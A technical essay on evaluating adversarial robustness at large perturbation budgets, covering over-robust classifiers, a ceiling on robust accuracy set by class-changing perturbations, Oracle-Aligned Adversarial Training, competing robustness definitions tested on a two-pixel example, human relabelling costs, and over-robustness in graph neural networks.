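Researchers often test a network at larger perturbation budgets than the one they trained it on. Some plot robust accuracy against budget, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes as a richer picture than a score at a single budget. Readers usually take a higher curve to mean a better network. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) compares two MNIST defences under a one-step attack. One defence's accuracy falls below 50% at a budget of 72/255 and the other's at 96/255, which the paper counts in favour of the second. But 96/255 is about 0.38, and within a budget of 0.4 a person with an image editor can change how people read most MNIST digits. A classifier that always agreed with people would lose most of its robust accuracy near that budget.

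### The score of a perfect classifier

Let q(ε) be the share of test images that have an image of another class within the budget. In terms of the label-changing distance,

$$q(\varepsilon)=\Pr_x\big[\varepsilon^*(x)\le\varepsilon\big]$$

If a classifier agrees with the oracle on every image that has a class, its answer changes whenever the class changes. It therefore fails the robustness test on every image whose class can be changed within the budget, so its robust accuracy is at most 1 − q(ε). It reaches this bound if it also keeps the original label on any unreadable images within the budget, for which the oracle gives no answer.

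In the two-pixel example, an image is bright if its left pixel is at least 0.5. Suppose half of the test images have a left pixel of 0.3 (dark), the other half have 0.95 (bright), and the right pixel is always 0. The dark images change class at a distance of 0.2 and the bright ones at just over 0.45. A perfect classifier scores 100% at budgets below 0.2, 50% from 0.2 to 0.45, and 0% beyond. A classifier that puts the boundary at 0.625, halfway between the two kinds of test image, scores 100% at every budget up to 0.32. At a budget of 0.3 it scores twice as high as the perfect classifier, but it mislabels every image with a left pixel between 0.5 and 0.625 as dark.

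The areas under the two curves don't distinguish the classifiers either. The area under a perfect classifier's curve is the average label-changing distance, which is 0.325 here. Moving the boundary to 0.625 adds 0.125 to the robust radius of the dark images and subtracts 0.125 from that of the bright ones, so the area stays the same. *Evaluating the Evaluators* uses this area to compare attacks on the same model, where this problem does not arise, and warns against comparing it between models with different accuracy on clean images.

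### How many invariance examples a high score implies

Let A(ε) be a classifier's robust accuracy. On that share of the test set, the classifier returns the original label everywhere within the budget. If one of those images also has an image of another class within the budget, the classifier mislabels it, and it is an invariance adversarial example. The two shares must overlap if they add up to more than 1. The share of test images with at least one invariance adversarial example, I(ε), therefore satisfies

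$$I(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;A(\varepsilon)+q(\varepsilon)-1$$

For MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, the certified model gives A = 0.87 and the hand-edited digits give q = 0.88, so the bound is 0.87 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.75.

This rough estimate does not appear in the paper by Tramèr and colleagues. Because the 88% comes from only 50 digits, the bound could be anywhere from 63% to 81%.

The formula's bound can also be too high, because a score from an attack may overstate A, or too low, because a human search may understate q. A certificate removes the first error, because it never overstates A. The table applies the formula to four models at 0.4, where a perfect classifier would score at most about 12%.

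| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Digits with an invariance example, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 7% | no bound |
| Binary-ABS | 60% | 48% |
| Certified model | 87% (proven) | 75% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.4 | 90% | 78% |

The other three scores come from attacks, so the figures of 48% and 78% are estimates, not guarantees.

The network trained at 0.3 scores 7%, which is closer to the perfect classifier's 12% than the 90% scored by the network trained at 0.4. The usual reading is instead that the first network collapses as soon as the budget exceeds the one it was trained for, and that the second fixes the problem. The 7% score doesn't make the first network a good one, though. Projected gradient descent looks for any change that alters the network's answer, and most of the changes it finds probably don't turn the image into a different digit. A network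 could even score exactly 12% by being robust on the wrong 12% of digits. A score above 12% therefore proves that a network is over-robust, but a score of 12% or less doesn't prove that it isn't.

At a budget of 0.3, estimates of q range from 14% to 26%. If the attack score is accurate, a network that scores 92% at this budget has invariance examples for at least 6% of the digits under the lowest estimate and at least 18% under the highest.

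### Reading a curve

If the budget is below the smallest label-changing distance in the test set, then q is 0, a perfect classifier can score 100%, and a higher score is better. Once some images can change class, a perfect classifier's maximum score falls below 100%. A score above that maximum proves that the network is over-robust. Below it, a rising score may mean that the network ignores more harmless changes or more changes of class. Likewise, a score may fall because the network correctly responds to more changes of class. People have to look at the perturbed images to tell which explanation is right, because the maximum depends on q.

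On CIFAR-10 at the usual 8/255, robust accuracy is still far below the ceiling. Raters found that about 2.8% of the attacked test images clearly showed another class, which puts the ceiling at 97% or lower, while the best network in that study scored 74%. The true share, q, may well be higher, since the raters saw only images that had fooled one network. But a score of 74% would exceed the ceiling only if q were above about 26%, nine times what they found. Raising robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore still mostly means removing real errors.

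Much less is known about larger budgets on CIFAR-10. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter showed in 2018 that L∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers, so q is probably large at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues also suspect that two defences aimed at robustness to 32/255 are already too invariant. Nobody seems to have measured q between 8/255 and 25/255. The networks that researchers have tested at 16/255 mostly score between 10% and 35%, so the bound could show that they are too invariant only if at least 65% of the images could change class.

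### Training for 16/255

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, by Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues, is a serious attempt to say what a defence should do in this range. They call 16/255 a moderate budget for CIFAR-10, at which some perturbed images look unchanged and others look partly like another class. At 32/255 many images change class, so they consider robustness there of no practical relevance. For 16/255 they set three ideal goals:

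- If the perturbed image keeps its class, the network should keep its label.
- If the class changes, the network should give the new class.
- If the image has no class, any answer will do.

In place of human labels, Addepalli and colleagues let the type of attack decide which goal applies. Because gradient attacks on robust networks tend to draw features of another class, they treat the results of large ones as class-changing and take the network's own prediction as the new class. To make class-preserving images, they add a penalty to the gradient attack:

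$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{CE}(\tilde{x},y)-\lambda\cdot \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\tilde{x})$$

The first term is the network's error on the perturbed image x̃, and the second is the learned perceptual distance between x̃ and the original x. A larger λ keeps x̃ closer in appearance to x and weakens the attack. LPIPS separated the two kinds of image when it was based on an adversarially trained network, but not when it was based on an ordinary network, as it usually is.

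Their training method is called Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training and works as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, the attack budget is 4/255. It then rises steadily to 16/255.
2. Up to 12/255, the method is ordinary adversarial training. The network learns to give a perturbed image the same prediction as the clean one.
3. Above 12/255, the method alternates between the two kinds of attack. After an attack with the LPIPS penalty, the network still learns to match its prediction on the clean image.
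4. After an attack without the penalty, the network learns to match a blend of two predictions, one for the clean image and one for an image perturbed by at least 16/255. The weight on the clean prediction falls from 1 to 0.8 as training goes on.

Suppose the network is 90% confident that a clean image is a frog and gives deer 5%. After a large attack the image looks like a deer, and the network gives deer 80% and frog 10%. With weights of 0.8 on the clean prediction and 0.2 on the attacked one, the blended target is 74% frog and 20% deer. The network learns to be less sure that the attacked image is a frog, but it still learns to answer "frog". With these weights, whenever the network is more than 62.5% confident in the clean label, that label remains the most likely in the blended target. The method therefore pushes the network less strongly towards invariance, but falls well short of the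 second goal, which is to predict the new class.

Addepalli and colleagues also offer a theorem that the penalized attack yields class-preserving images for some value of λ. The proof assumes that a class-changing image must lie far away in the learned distance, which is the point in doubt. The proof also relies on making λ very large, and a large enough penalty leaves the image almost untouched. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust the λ = 1 they use in practice.

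#### What the numbers show

The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. GAMA is a strong gradient attack. Square is a random search that queries the network 5,000 times without using gradients. Addepalli and colleagues use it at 16/255 because they consider the images it produces class-preserving. AWP, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, also perturbs the network's weights during training.

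| Training method and budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard adversarial training, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| AWP, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| AWP, 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Oracle-aligned, 16/255 | 80.2% | 50.9% | 22.7% | 31.2% |

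Standard adversarial training at 16/255 gives the highest robust accuracy at 16/255, but its clean accuracy is 16 points lower than with training at 8/255, and it does worse at 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting demands, such as training the network to label an image "frog" when it has come to look like a deer. For AWP, the larger training budget lowered every score, including the one at 16/255. To keep the comparison fair, Addepalli and colleagues tuned the main baselines to a clean accuracy of about 80%. The oracle-aligned network is slightly better than those baselines at 8/255 and clearly better at 16/255.

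Comparing the method with and without its LPIPS penalty and blended target is more informative. Without them, it scores higher at 16/255 under GAMA (24.9% against 22.7%) but lower on clean images (77.2% against 80.2%). The full method's lower robust accuracy fits a network that has learned to follow some changes of class, but it could equally come from ordinary errors. Only human labels for the perturbed images could distinguish the two explanations, and the paper reports none.

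Using Square has the same weakness. The network trained in the standard way at 8/255 has 26.5% accuracy under Square and 15.8% under GAMA. Some of this gap may come from class-changing images that GAMA finds and Square doesn't, and some from Square being a weaker attack.

Addepalli and colleagues also noticed in their examples that low-contrast images change class at budgets where high-contrast images do not. They therefore treat only 4/255 as imperceptible on SVHN, where many images have low contrast. They scored the networks separately on groups of images with increasing contrast, and their method's advantage over AWP grew with contrast. Grouping images by contrast is a sensible way to lower q without labelling anything, because a score at 16/255 means more on images that rarely change class at that budget. It still needs a human check, since the researchers based the link with contrast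 on their own inspection of examples.

#### Training at 12/255 and 16/255 in 2025

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks at three perturbation budgets. They report both the best and the last robust accuracy because robust accuracy on test images usually peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines.

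| Training budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The table in the paper gives no test budget, but each network probably faced attacks at its own training budget. The standard network that Addepalli and colleagues trained at 16/255 scored about 46% at 8/255 and 27% at 16/255, and 31.3% is much closer to 27%. If the test budgets did differ, the three rows can't be compared as measures of quality. Even a perfect classifier would score lower at 16/255 than at 8/255, though nobody knows by how much.

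Wei and colleagues explain part of the decline without changes of class. They measured how much a network relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. At its best point, the network trained at 8/255 scored 25.6 on this measure, against 18.9 at 12/255 and 17.5 at 16/255. In an artificial problem with three classes, they proved that adversarial training above a certain budget gives shared features no weight, even though using them always makes a correct answer under attack more likely. A wheel rules out frogs and birds, for example, so a network that ignores wheels makes avoidable mistakes. Low robust accuracy at 16/255 can therefore come from a poor training method as well as from images that have changed class.

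### What large budgets are good for

Scores at very large budgets remain useful for testing the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to plot the attack's success rate against the budget, check that a larger budget always raises it, and extend the plot until the attack succeeds on every image. Under an L∞ budget of 1, the ball around any image contains every possible image. Unless the classifier gives every image the same label, some image in the ball gets a different label, so the true robust accuracy is 0%. An attack that leaves accuracy at 30% under this budget has therefore failed.

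When robust accuracy levels off well above zero as the budget grows, the usual cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient near an image no longer points towards changes that would fool the network. A gradient attack then fails to find those changes, so the network looks robust at every budget, including the standard one.

*SDM* (2026) compares attacks on CIFAR-100, a data set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. On one network, the success rate of a well-known attack stayed at 89.03% for the two largest L2 budgets, while another attack reached 99.96%. The first attack's failure on the remaining 11% of images therefore reflected a limit of the attack, not robustness in the network. This holds whether or not those images still showed their original class, since the comparison only tests whether an attack can change the network's answer.

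Addepalli and colleagues ran this check on 1,000 test images from each of two data sets, and their network's accuracy fell steadily to zero as the budget grew. The check is one-sided, because a weak attack will also reduce accuracy to zero at a large enough budget. Passing it therefore doesn't prove that the attack is strong at 8/255. The height of the accuracy curve before it reaches zero doesn't rank the networks either.

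Large changes can also test the network itself if people have confirmed that the changes preserve the class. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid geometric patterns over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. At the hardest setting the pattern was about half opaque, which can change a pixel value by as much as 0.5. Six people labelled 25 photographs at each difficulty level without a time limit, and their average accuracy was over 93% at every level. Several of the five models got much worse from the easiest level on.

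For changes like these, an error counted against the model is almost always a real error, however large the norm. The sample is small, though, and the result applies only to these patterns, not to an attacker who can choose any change of the same size.

### Who relabels the images

Estimating q requires human labels, which cost less than researchers tend to assume. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected over 34,000 ratings of about 10,000 images from 346 people online. They recommend paying £2.70 for an 18-minute session, or about £9 an hour. Each person gave about 100 ratings, so a rating costs a little under 3 pence before platform fees. At that rate, five votes on an attacked version of every CIFAR-10 test image would cost about £1,400, or about £70 for a sample of 500 images.

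Their participants rated whether an image looked modified, and choosing among ten classes may take a different amount of time. But the cost would have to be many times higher to be an obstacle to testing.

Collecting human votes on training images would be expensive. Addepalli and colleagues typically ran 110 passes through about 50,000 training images, perturbing each image anew on every pass. Five votes on each of the resulting 5.5 million images would cost about £750,000, and training another network would require votes on a new set of images.

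The harder part of testing is finding the most convincing images to show people. The share q counts test images that have any class-changing image within the budget, so people must see the best candidate for each test image, and an attack on one network may not produce it. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, a person using an image editor succeeded in changing the class more than twice as often as the algorithm did.

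The *SCOOTER* study is also a useful model for recruiting raters. Fazlija and colleagues screened out people who failed a colour-vision test or misunderstood the task, checked for inattention, and worded the job advertisement to avoid hinting at the study's purpose.

Several researchers have tried to replace human raters with a model. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 recognised the original class much less often than people did, so relying on GPT-4 alone would have greatly overstated how many images no longer showed that class. Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o consistently flagged altered images as modified for only four of the six attacks they studied, even though noticing a modification is easier than naming the class. They recommend using it as a first screen before a human study.

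Newer models do not remove the difficulty, because attackers can fool them too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 images per model, each altered so that the model would describe something else. Three people read the models' answers and judged the attacks successful in 92%, 79% and 62% of cases, respectively. An automated judge scoring the same answers agreed with the people in 93.7% of cases. A model can therefore judge text about an image reliably even if it cannot reliably judge the image itself.

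These attacks targeted the same models that gave the answers, so the failure rates would probably be lower on images made to fool a small CIFAR-10 network. But adversarial images made for one network often fool others, and a labeller that makes the same mistakes as the tested network would report a change of class where people see none.

A model can still save labour if people check a sample of its answers. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 attacked images as showing another class, and people confirm 300 of them. People then label a random 500 of the 9,500 images that the model did not flag, and find that 5 have changed class. That is 1%, or about 95 of the 9,500. The estimate is 395 changed images, or about 4%, from labelling 1,000 images instead of 10,000. Without the second sample, the estimate would leave out the invariance adversarial examples, which are the changes that both the network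 and its stand-in labeller missed.

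## Definitions of robustness that let the true class change

Human labels can correct a robustness score after an evaluation. Several researchers have instead proposed definitions of robustness that don't require a classifier to keep its answer when the true class changes. A small test case helps compare these definitions.

Take two-pixel images again, which people call "bright" if the left pixel is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Suppose a data set holds three images, all with a right pixel of 0. Their left pixels are 0.05 (dark), 0.4 (dark) and 0.9 (bright). The image at 0.4 is near the class boundary, since a change of 0.1 makes it bright. The image at 0.05 is far from it, since it needs a change of 0.45. Three classifiers label the whole data set correctly:

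- The exact classifier answers "bright" when the left pixel is at least 0.5, as people do.
- The late classifier answers "bright" only from 0.65, halfway between 0.4 and 0.9.
- The sum classifier answers "bright" when the two pixels add up to at least 0.5.

The late classifier is over-robust because it still outputs "dark" when the left pixel is 0.6. The sum classifier is fragile because raising the right pixel changes its output but not the true class. A good definition should accept the exact classifier and reject the other two. Under the usual definition with an L∞ budget of 0.2, however, the late classifier passes on both dark images and the exact classifier fails on the near one.

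### Scoring against the class of the changed image

The most direct repair replaces the original label with the oracle's label for the perturbed image. This is the error-region definition of Diochnos and colleagues. With unreadable images left out, the formula is:

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;\mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\neq\bot}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq\mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\}\Big]$$

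The exact classifier now passes on the near image. The late classifier fails because it classifies an image with a left pixel of 0.6 as dark, and the sum classifier fails because it classifies an image with pixels 0.4 and 0.2 as bright. All three pass on the far image at this budget.

The formula also removes the upper limit on the budget, because a perfect classifier passes at any radius. A tester could therefore raise the budget to 1, where the late and sum classifiers would fail on the far image too.

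The drawback is that someone has to supply the oracle's answer throughout the ball. An attack that takes 40 steps on each of 10,000 test images visits 400,000 images, and to find a disagreement it would need to know what people see in each one. Zhang and Sun distinguish this kind of robustness, which requires a correct answer at every neighbouring input, from consistency with a correctly labelled centre. They consider the first harder to achieve, especially when an input's class is uncertain.

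Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a related definition that counts only the changes that preserve the true class. They write g for a reference classifier, which for images is human vision:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)\}-\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq g(x)\}\Big]$$

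The subtraction removes images that the model gets wrong without an attack, because ordinary accuracy already covers those errors. The result is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can make it misclassify without changing the true class.

The exact classifier passes on both images, and the sum classifier fails on the near one. But the late classifier also passes on both, because the attacker is not allowed to raise the left pixel of the near image to 0.5, and the late classifier is correct below 0.5. Under this definition, as under any that leaves out changes of class, a classifier's failure to detect such changes does not count against it.

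Suggala and colleagues used their definition to argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They let g be a Bayes optimal classifier, which gives each input its most likely class, and add the adversarial risk, with any weight, to the ordinary error. They prove that any classifier that minimizes this sum is also Bayes optimal. However, their definition of Bayes optimal covers only inputs that can occur in the data. The late classifier is Bayes optimal on the three-image data set and has an adversarial risk of 0, so it also minimizes the sum.

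They also found that the usual definition is harmless when no image in the data lies within the budget of a point where the reference classifier's output changes. If people are the reference, this means that q(ε), the share of images whose class can change within the budget, is 0. If no Bayes optimal classifier meets this condition, giving enough weight to the usual adversarial risk produces a classifier with more ordinary errors than necessary.

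They checked this on artificial points in two squares whose nearest edges lie 2 apart. A point's label matched its square 70% of the time, so the lowest possible error was 30%. Linear classifiers trained at L∞ budgets up to 1 reached that error. Above 1, the error could be higher, but only when the adversarial part of the objective had a large weight.

Ordinary adversarial examples still exist under definitions that let the true class change. Suggala and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose error is within 2 percentage points of the best possible. An attacker can still fool it on at least 95% of inputs without changing the true class, because it puts a tiny weight on each of many irrelevant features and the attacker can exploit all of them at once.

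### Matching the class probabilities

People sometimes disagree about an image, and a definition can use their disagreement. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, compare the model's probabilities with the true probability of each class at the perturbed input. They call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

$$R_{\mathrm{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y\,|\,x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y\,|\,x')\big)\Big]$$

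Here p_d is the true distribution of classes, p_θ is the model's, and B(x) is the set of permitted inputs around x. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The usual training error has p_d(y | x) in place of p_d(y | x′), so it requires the model to match the original image's class probabilities everywhere in B(x).

Suppose A and B are altered images of the digit 3, each within the perturbation budget of the other. 10% of people read A as a 5, 40% read B as a 5, and everyone else reads a 3. The table compares a model whose probabilities match these percentages with one that gives both images a 25% probability of being a 5.

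| Model | Usual error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (10% and 40%) | 0.27 | 0 |
| 25% for both images | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The usual robust error is lower for the model that ignores the difference between A and B, although both images have the same most common label. Pang and colleagues call it a paradox that the true distribution does not minimise this error. They think this mismatch causes part of the loss of accuracy in adversarial training.

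In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Pang and colleagues looked for a way to reduce SCORE indirectly. They replaced the KL divergence with a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and proved that

$$|R_{\mathrm{usual}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{usual}}+C$$

where C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the permitted set. Reducing the usual error therefore lowers a ceiling on SCORE at first. Once the usual error falls below C, further reductions force SCORE up. In a one-dimensional example with C of about 0.12, this happened after roughly 100 training steps. The model then became smoother than the true distribution.

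For photographs, they kept the original label as the training target and replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.4% to 49.6%. In a larger network trained with a million generated images, the same change raised clean accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% and accuracy under attack by 0.3 points. These gains come from a different measure of training error and don't show that the networks follow changes of class.

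The same limit applies to Pang and colleagues' evaluation. When people agree about every image, SCORE reduces to the oracle-based formula, which rejects the late classifier. For testing, however, they assume that the most likely class stays constant within the ball, which reduces the formula to robust accuracy. They consider a constant class reasonable and object only to constant probabilities. At 8/255 the assumption holds for most CIFAR-10 images. They also note that SCORE would allow B(x) to be any set, but at larger radii their assumption would fail and someone would have to supply the true classes.

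### Regions that follow an ideal classifier

Giving each image its own radius avoids the need to label any perturbed image, provided that someone can say how large the radius should be. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, take it from an ideal classifier h*:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{ar}}(h,x,y)=\mathbf{1}\big[\,h(x)\neq y\;\text{ or }\;\mathcal{B}^{h^*}(x)\not\subseteq\mathcal{B}^{h}(x)\,\big]$$

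For any classifier h, the set 𝓑ʰ(x) is the largest ball around x on which h assigns a single label. A model makes an error at x if it mislabels x or if its label changes within the ideal classifier's ball around x. If people are the ideal classifier, this ball has a radius of 0.1 around the near image and 0.45 around the far one. Under this definition, the sum classifier fails on both images, whereas testing with a fixed budget of 0.2 did not reveal its weakness at the far one.

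Their example has four points in a plane. Two points of different classes lie 0.2 apart on the left, and another such pair lies 1.1 apart on the right. A horizontal boundary that separates both pairs is fully robust at a radius of 0.1, the largest the left pair allows. But this boundary can pass within 0.1 of the lower right point, while a curved one could stay about five times as far from both points on the right. Unlike a fixed radius, the adaptive loss can distinguish the two boundaries.

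The loss does not penalize a classifier that changes its prediction too late, because the loss only requires the model's ball to be at least as large as the ideal one. The model's prediction can therefore stay the same far beyond the ideal ball.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, whose objection to a single radius concerned points at different distances from the other class, replace the ball with a region of any shape:

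$$V_x=\{x'\;:\;\rho(x,x')<\rho(\text{other class},x')\}$$

The function ρ is a distance, and the region V_x contains every point closer to x than to any possible data point of the other class. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest data point has the highest possible accuracy, even when an answer counts as correct only if it holds throughout V_x. There is also a proof that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every data point.

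The regions depend on the direction of a change as well as its size. Under the L2 norm, the near image's region contains every image with a left pixel below 0.65, whatever the right pixel. It therefore includes a harmless rise of 0.9 in the right pixel, whereas any ball large enough to include that rise would also include class changes. But the region extends to 0.65, past the true class boundary at 0.5, so the exact classifier fails on the near image and the late classifier is the ideal that the definition recommends.

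Chowdhury and Urner's ideal classifier has the same property. Where data exist, it gives the most likely class. Elsewhere, it gives the class of the nearest data, because the distribution doesn't determine a class for images that never occur. People can still label those images, and in the two-pixel case their label differs from the nearest data point's label between 0.5 and 0.65.

### Distances that weigh some changes more than others

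Another group of proposals keeps one budget but replaces the norm with a perceptual distance, one that tries to match how different two images look. In the two-pixel case, a suitable distance might be the larger of the change in the left pixel and one twentieth of the change in the right pixel:

$$d(x,x')=\max\big(|\Delta_{\text{left}}|,\;\tfrac{1}{20}|\Delta_{\text{right}}|\big)$$

A budget of 0.09 then allows every change to the right pixel and excludes every change of class in the three images. The exact classifier passes, and the sum classifier fails on both dark images. But the late classifier passes again, and the far image gets the same budget as the near one, so its left pixel may rise by only 0.09 although a rise of 0.4 would not change the image's class.

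For photographs, researchers have to learn the weights. DreamSim starts from large vision models and adjusts them to fit many human judgements of similarity. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* treats it as the best such distance available in early 2025, but objects that attackers can fool every distance based on a neural network, which was also the difficulty with LPIPS.

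Their own proposal uses no neural network. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* calls a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class. It measures the threat of a perturbation δ by how far δ goes along the most dangerous of these directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\ \text{unsafe}}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

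The numerator is the length of δ along the direction u, and g(x, u) is the distance from x to the class boundary in that direction. A perturbation that reaches the boundary has a threat of at least 1, because its own direction is unsafe. A threat limit below 1 therefore excludes all class changes, whether x is near the class boundary or far from it.

The formula also excludes some harmless changes. At the near image, raising both pixels equally changes the class after an L2 distance of about 0.14. Raising the right pixel alone by 0.9 is harmless, but this change has a component of 0.64 in the same direction, so the formula assigns it a threat of 4.5, which exceeds the limit of 1. That limit permits raising the right pixel by less than 0.2 at the near image and less than 0.9 at the far one. Both bounds are twice what a safe ball would permit, but less than the whole range.

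Nobody knows the exact class boundary for photographs, so the practical version takes its unsafe directions from training images with other labels. In the three-image data set, the only bright image differs from the dark ones in the left pixel alone, so changes to the right pixel have zero threat at any size. The practical version gets this right only because of which images the data set happens to contain. If the bright image also had a right pixel of 0.5, harmless changes to the right pixel would count as threats.

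The practical measure's permitted sets are convex (they contain the straight line between any two of their points), so attacks can easily pull an image back into them. The researchers adapted AutoAttack to do this. They also report that the measure separates safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim. Users can add information about the task, such as which pixels belong to the object or which classes are closely related. For example, a change from one dog breed to another could count as less serious than a change from dog to truck.

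### Removing the images that have changed

The simplest proposal leaves the definition alone and removes invalid images from the test set. If N is the number of test images, the corrected score is

$$A_{\text{valid}}=\frac{N_{\text{right}}}{N-N_{\text{invalid}}}$$

The CIFAR-10 study that found 727 invalid images corrected its best network's score in this way. The correction needs human labels only for the successful attacks, and it avoids counting a change in the true class as an error.

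In the two-pixel case, an attack on the exact classifier turns the near image bright, so reviewers remove it and the classifier gets a perfect score on the far image. The sum classifier also gets a perfect score, although it has a real fault. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.2 would typically raise both pixels as far as possible, to 0.6 and 0.2. That image is bright, so reviewers would remove it, even though raising only the right pixel would have fooled the classifier without changing the class. A tester could fix this by searching again for a class-preserving attack before removing an image. This amounts to estimating the adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues.

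Removal cannot reveal over-robustness either. No attack beats the late classifier within 0.2, so reviewers never look at its images.

### The near and far images under each definition

Each cell of the table gives the result for the near image, then the far one. The budget is 0.2 unless the definition sets its own.

| Definition | Exact classifier | Late classifier | Sum classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
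| Original label within a fixed radius | fail, pass | pass, pass | fail, pass |
| Oracle's label for the changed image | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, pass |
| Class-preserving changes only | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, pass |
| Own radius, with people as the ideal classifier | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, fail |
| Own region, from the nearest data | fail, pass | pass, pass | fail, fail |
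| Weighted distance, budget 0.09 | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, fail |
| Exact directional threat, limit just below 1 | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, fail |
| Invalid images removed | removed, pass | pass, pass | removed, pass |

Only the oracle's label for the changed image can show that a classifier has kept its old label after the true class changed. Definitions that restrict the permitted changes can be excellent tests for fragility, but none of them cover a model's behaviour after the true class changes. A complete test must separately count the changes that a model wrongly ignores.

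### Graphs, where the true class is known by construction

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) carried out such a count on artificial graphs in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as user accounts joined by friendships. A graph neural network classifies a node from its features and those of its neighbours, and an attacker tries to change the classification by adding or removing edges. The budget is usually the number of edges the attacker may change. People cannot tell by looking at a large graph whether a node still belongs to its class after these changes, so researchers had assumed that it does.

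Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes by a recipe that adds one node at a time:

1. Choose the node's class, one of two, by a fair coin toss.
2. Draw 21 feature values from a bell curve centred on the average for that class. A number K sets the distance between the two class averages, in standard deviations.
3. Link the node to each earlier node with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

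A typical node ends up with about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other. Since the researchers know how the graphs are generated, they can calculate which class is more likely for any node, given its features and edges, and they use this Bayes optimal answer as the reference. At K = 0.1 the features are nearly useless. The best classifier gets 50.8% right from the features alone and 89.7% when it also uses the edges. At K = 5 it gets 99.3% right from the features alone.

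They then connected test nodes to nodes of the other class. At K = 1, one new edge changed the reference answer for 9.1% of nodes, and three new edges changed it for 46.8%. Allowing up to two more new edges than the node already had changed it for 99.4%. Typical budgets for graphs therefore allow many perturbations that change a node's true class.

Gosch and colleagues call a changed graph an over-robust example if the reference answer has changed and the model, which was right before, still gives the old one. Apart from the reference classifier and the graph, this is the definition of an invariance adversarial example. To measure how common the problem is, they compare two averages over the test nodes:

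$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

R(f) is the number of edge changes the model f withstands, divided by the node's number of edges. R(f, g) counts only the changes f withstands before the reference answer g switches. If a model keeps its answer for four changes and the reference for three, a quarter of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

The table gives their results for a budget equal to the node's number of edges. The weak attack links a node to the nodes of the other class whose features most resemble its own, which disturbs a model as little as possible. Nettack is an established attack designed to fool the model.

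| Classifier | K | Attack | Share of robustness that is over-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges | 0.1 | weak | 43% |
| Network that ignores edges | 2 | Nettack | 19.2% |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.5 | weak | 30.3% |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.5 | Nettack | 11.4% |
| Graph convolutional network with label propagation | 0.5 | weak | 20.9% |

The 43% figure comes from a network that ignores edges. Its answer never changes when an attacker changes them, so 43% is the most over-robustness the weak attack can reveal. The network is not a useful classifier, and at K = 0.1 it is barely better than guessing. The figure matters because the graph neural networks, which do use edges, came close to it under the same attack.

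Label propagation reduced over-robustness with little extra computation. It starts from the known labels and the network's predictions for the other nodes, then repeatedly blends each node's label with those of its neighbours, so a new edge to a node of the other class directly affects the prediction. The graph convolutional network's over-robust share fell from 30.3% to 20.9% without any loss of accuracy on test nodes. Label propagation also often improved resistance to ordinary attacks when the edges carried useful information.

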